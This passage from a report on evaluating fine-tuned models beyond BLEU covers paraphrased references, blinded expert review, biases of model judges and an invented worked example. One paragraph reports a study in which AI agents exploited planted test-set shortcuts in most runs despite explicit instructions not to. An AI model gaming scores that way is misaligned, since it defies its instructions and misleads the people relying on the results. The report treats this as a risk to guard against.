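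The evaluator could test the X-ray model on reports from a later year at the same hospital and on reports from a different hospital. The later reports come from new examinations but have the same house style. The other hospital's reports differ in style, patients and equipment, so a smaller BLEU gain there wouldn't show which difference was responsible. A clinical score such as CheXbert F1 would help distinguish these explanations. If the clinical gain persisted at the second hospital but the BLEU gain did not, the model probably learned to read X-rays better and also learned the first hospital's style.

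Whoever tunes the model, whether a person or an AI agent, should have no access to the new test set. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) gave seven agents prediction tasks with shortcuts planted in the data, such as near-duplicates of test items in the training set. The shortcuts raised the public score but didn't work on a hidden test set. The agents exploited them in 57.1 per cent of runs, and an explicit instruction not to do so made little difference. The tasks used tables of numbers, but an agent told to raise BLEU could find similar shortcuts in text.

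### Rewritten references

If a gain comes from learning the references' usual phrasing, it should shrink when the references use different words. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2020) tested this on English-to-German news in *Human-Paraphrased References Improve Neural Machine Translation*. They used references that linguists had paraphrased as much as possible, and built a translation system step by step. The table shows how each step changed BLEU on the same sentences.

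| Step | Original references | Paraphrased references |
|---|---|---|
| Adding machine-translated training data | −2.9 | +0.5 |
| Fine-tuning on 330,000 news sentences | +1.7 | +0.5 |
| Combining four models | +2.5 | −0.3 |

On a larger test set that also included sentences without paraphrased references, combining models added 1.9 points. A developer who used only the original references would have combined models and might have rejected the extra training data. Freitag and colleagues suspect that combining models favours common, average wording because the models' predictions agree on it most easily.

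The fine-tuning step is closest to the cases in this report. It raised BLEU on both the original and the paraphrased references, so the gain probably didn't come only from learning the references' usual phrases. The sizes of the two gains aren't directly comparable, though, because every version scored between 12 and 14 points on the paraphrased references and between 39 and 45 on the original ones. Half a point therefore means more on the paraphrased references.

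Freitag and colleagues then compared two systems, one tuned to the original references and one tuned to the paraphrases. The system tuned to the paraphrases scored 5.2 BLEU points lower on the original references, but professional linguists gave it a higher average rating, 4.72 out of 6 against 4.27. They also preferred its fluency 63.8 per cent of the time and the other system's 27.2 per cent of the time. The other system's BLEU advantage came largely from common phrases such as the German for "he said that". It had translated "Tomorrow's a different beast" literally, as a sentence about an animal. These ratings support paraphrased references in general, but nobody rated the effect of each step separately.

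Paraphrasing in a technical field will leave some of the original wording, because there are few ways to write "pneumothorax". A careless paraphrase can also change a fact, which is why Jeong and colleagues had radiologists check theirs. If a language model writes the paraphrases, they may favour models with a similar style. Using more than one rewriter would reduce this risk.

### Expert review of the content

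Expert review can settle questions that a comparison with references cannot, but its value depends on what the reviewers are asked to judge. Freitag and colleagues divided 20 linguists into two groups. One group judged fluency without seeing the English source, and the other saw the source and rated overall quality. This helped separate fluency from accuracy, although an overall rating can still mix the two.

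More specific questions reduce that problem. For an X-ray report, reviewers could answer "Does the report correctly state whether there is a pneumothorax, and on which side?" They should check the answer against the X-ray, since the reference may be wrong or incomplete. Before they begin, the evaluator should:

1. select cases at random, adding extra ones with rare but serious findings
2. put both models' reports under the same headings, in the same order and with the same formatting
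3. remove the models' names and randomise which report comes first
4. have two reviewers judge each case independently, with a third to settle disagreements.

Xin used this arrangement of reviewers for the maths problems. The first two reviewers agreed on 89.4 per cent of pairs. Reporting the agreement rate lets readers see how much the results depend on personal judgment.

Changing the layout can accidentally change the content, for example if a finding doesn't fit under any heading, so the evaluator should check a sample of the edited reports. Even with blinding, a reviewer may recognise the fine-tuned model by its stock phrases. This matters less when the reviewer is asked which side a pneumothorax is on than when asked which report is better. If the layout is useful to doctors, the evaluator can test it separately.

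### Whether a language model can replace the experts

Language models cost much less than human reviewers, but many of them favour formatted text. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five model judges on pairs of responses with identical content, one in plain prose and the other in markdown, which adds headings, bullet points and bold text. Four of the judges strongly preferred markdown. On a sample of 30 pairs, they chose it 73 to 97 per cent of the time, while two human annotators chose it 57 per cent of the time on average. The sample was small, but the gap is large enough to matter when evaluating a fine-tune that mainly teaches headings.

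Giving both responses the same layout removes this advantage, but wording can still mislead a judge. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) contains test items that pair a plain, correct answer with a false one written in a more impressive style. In one pair, the false answer is a maths solution with professional formatting. In another, the false answer cites a 2021 paper to support the claim that phones die if they charge past 100 per cent. An evaluator could write similar pairs about X-rays and reject any judge that often picks the false answer.

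It also helps to ask the judge about content alone. In *EmbGen*, Lenin, Nicastro and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on questions and answers about specialised documents, and reported overlap scores alongside a judge's ratings of factual accuracy and completeness. An answer counted as correct only if the judge rated its accuracy as strong and its completeness as at least adequate. This is better than asking which answer the judge prefers, but style may still influence a judge who is told to rate only content.

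Judges can be reliable on narrow questions, as they were when deciding whether two maths problems matched. Spiesberger and colleagues tested their judge against 190 pairs that people had labelled. They found that it recognised at least 96 per cent of the programming pairs that were equivalent or identical, but on one of the two tests it missed 30 per cent of those in which one problem covered only part of the other.

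A reasonable compromise is to have experts review a few hundred outputs, and to use an automated judge for the rest only if it agrees with the experts often enough on those. The evaluator should measure the judge's errors separately for the original and fine-tuned models, because a judge that is right 90 per cent of the time overall could still favour the fine-tuned model if it misses mistakes phrased in confident, professional wording.

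### An invented example

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on hospital reports and gets these BLEU scores, in points out of 100. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Model | Test items | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Original, with no format instructions or examples | all | 5 |
| Original, with the format and a few examples in the prompt | all | 15 |
| Fine-tuned | all | 35 |
| Fine-tuned | clean subset | 25 |

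A better prompt raises the original model's score from 5 to 15 without any training, so the fairer estimate of the gain from fine-tuning is 20 points, from 15 to 35, rather than the 30 points or sevenfold increase the developer could announce. That gain could come from style matching, contamination, better reading of X-rays, or format details that the prompt failed to convey. The fine-tuned model's score falls from 35 to 25 on the clean items, which suggests that overlapping items helped it, but the clean items might also be harder.

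There is no single correct way to divide the 30 points among format, contamination and better understanding, because BLEU multiplies its parts. Suppose a model's brevity penalty is 0.5 and the geometric mean of its precisions is 0.2, for a score of 10 points. Fine-tuning removes the penalty and doubles the mean precision, so the score rises to 40. If we count the change in length first, it adds 10 points and the better wording adds 20. If we count the wording first, which is equally valid, it adds 10 and the length adds 20.

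Scores on subsets don't average neatly either, because BLEU pools its counts across the whole test set.

The developer also can't subtract the original model's 15 from the fine-tuned model's 25, because the two scores come from different items. The prompted baseline needs a new score on the clean subset, and the conclusion depends heavily on the result:

| Prompted baseline on the clean subset | Remaining gain | Likely explanation |
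|---|---|---|
| 7 | 18 | The clean items are harder, and overlap explains little of the gain |
| 15 | 10 | Overlap explains a substantial part of the gain |
| 22 | 3 | Most of the gain depends on overlapping items |

If the baseline scores 15 again, the remaining 10-point gain is unlikely to come from copied test items, but it could still come entirely from house style. Scoring the same outputs against paraphrased references would give some indication of whether it does. If the gain nearly disappeared, style would be the leading explanation. If most of it remained, the developer would have a good reason to pay for expert review.

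Suppose radiologists then check 200 clean cases for the main finding. The prompted original gets 140 right and the fine-tuned model gets 154 right. The fine-tuned model is right in 28 cases where the original is wrong, and wrong in 14 where the original is right. If the models were equally accurate, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 4 per cent of the time. With half as many cases and a split of 14 to 7, that chance would be about 19 per cent, so a review of 100 cases could easily miss a real improvement of this size.

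If both models had got 140 reports right, the 10-point BLEU gain would have reflected a more familiar style but no increase in correct diagnoses. Even with the better result, the radiologists should closely review the 14 cases that only the fine-tuned model got wrong. Missing a large pneumothorax is far more serious than missing an old, healed rib fracture, but both errors lower the count of correct reports by the same amount.
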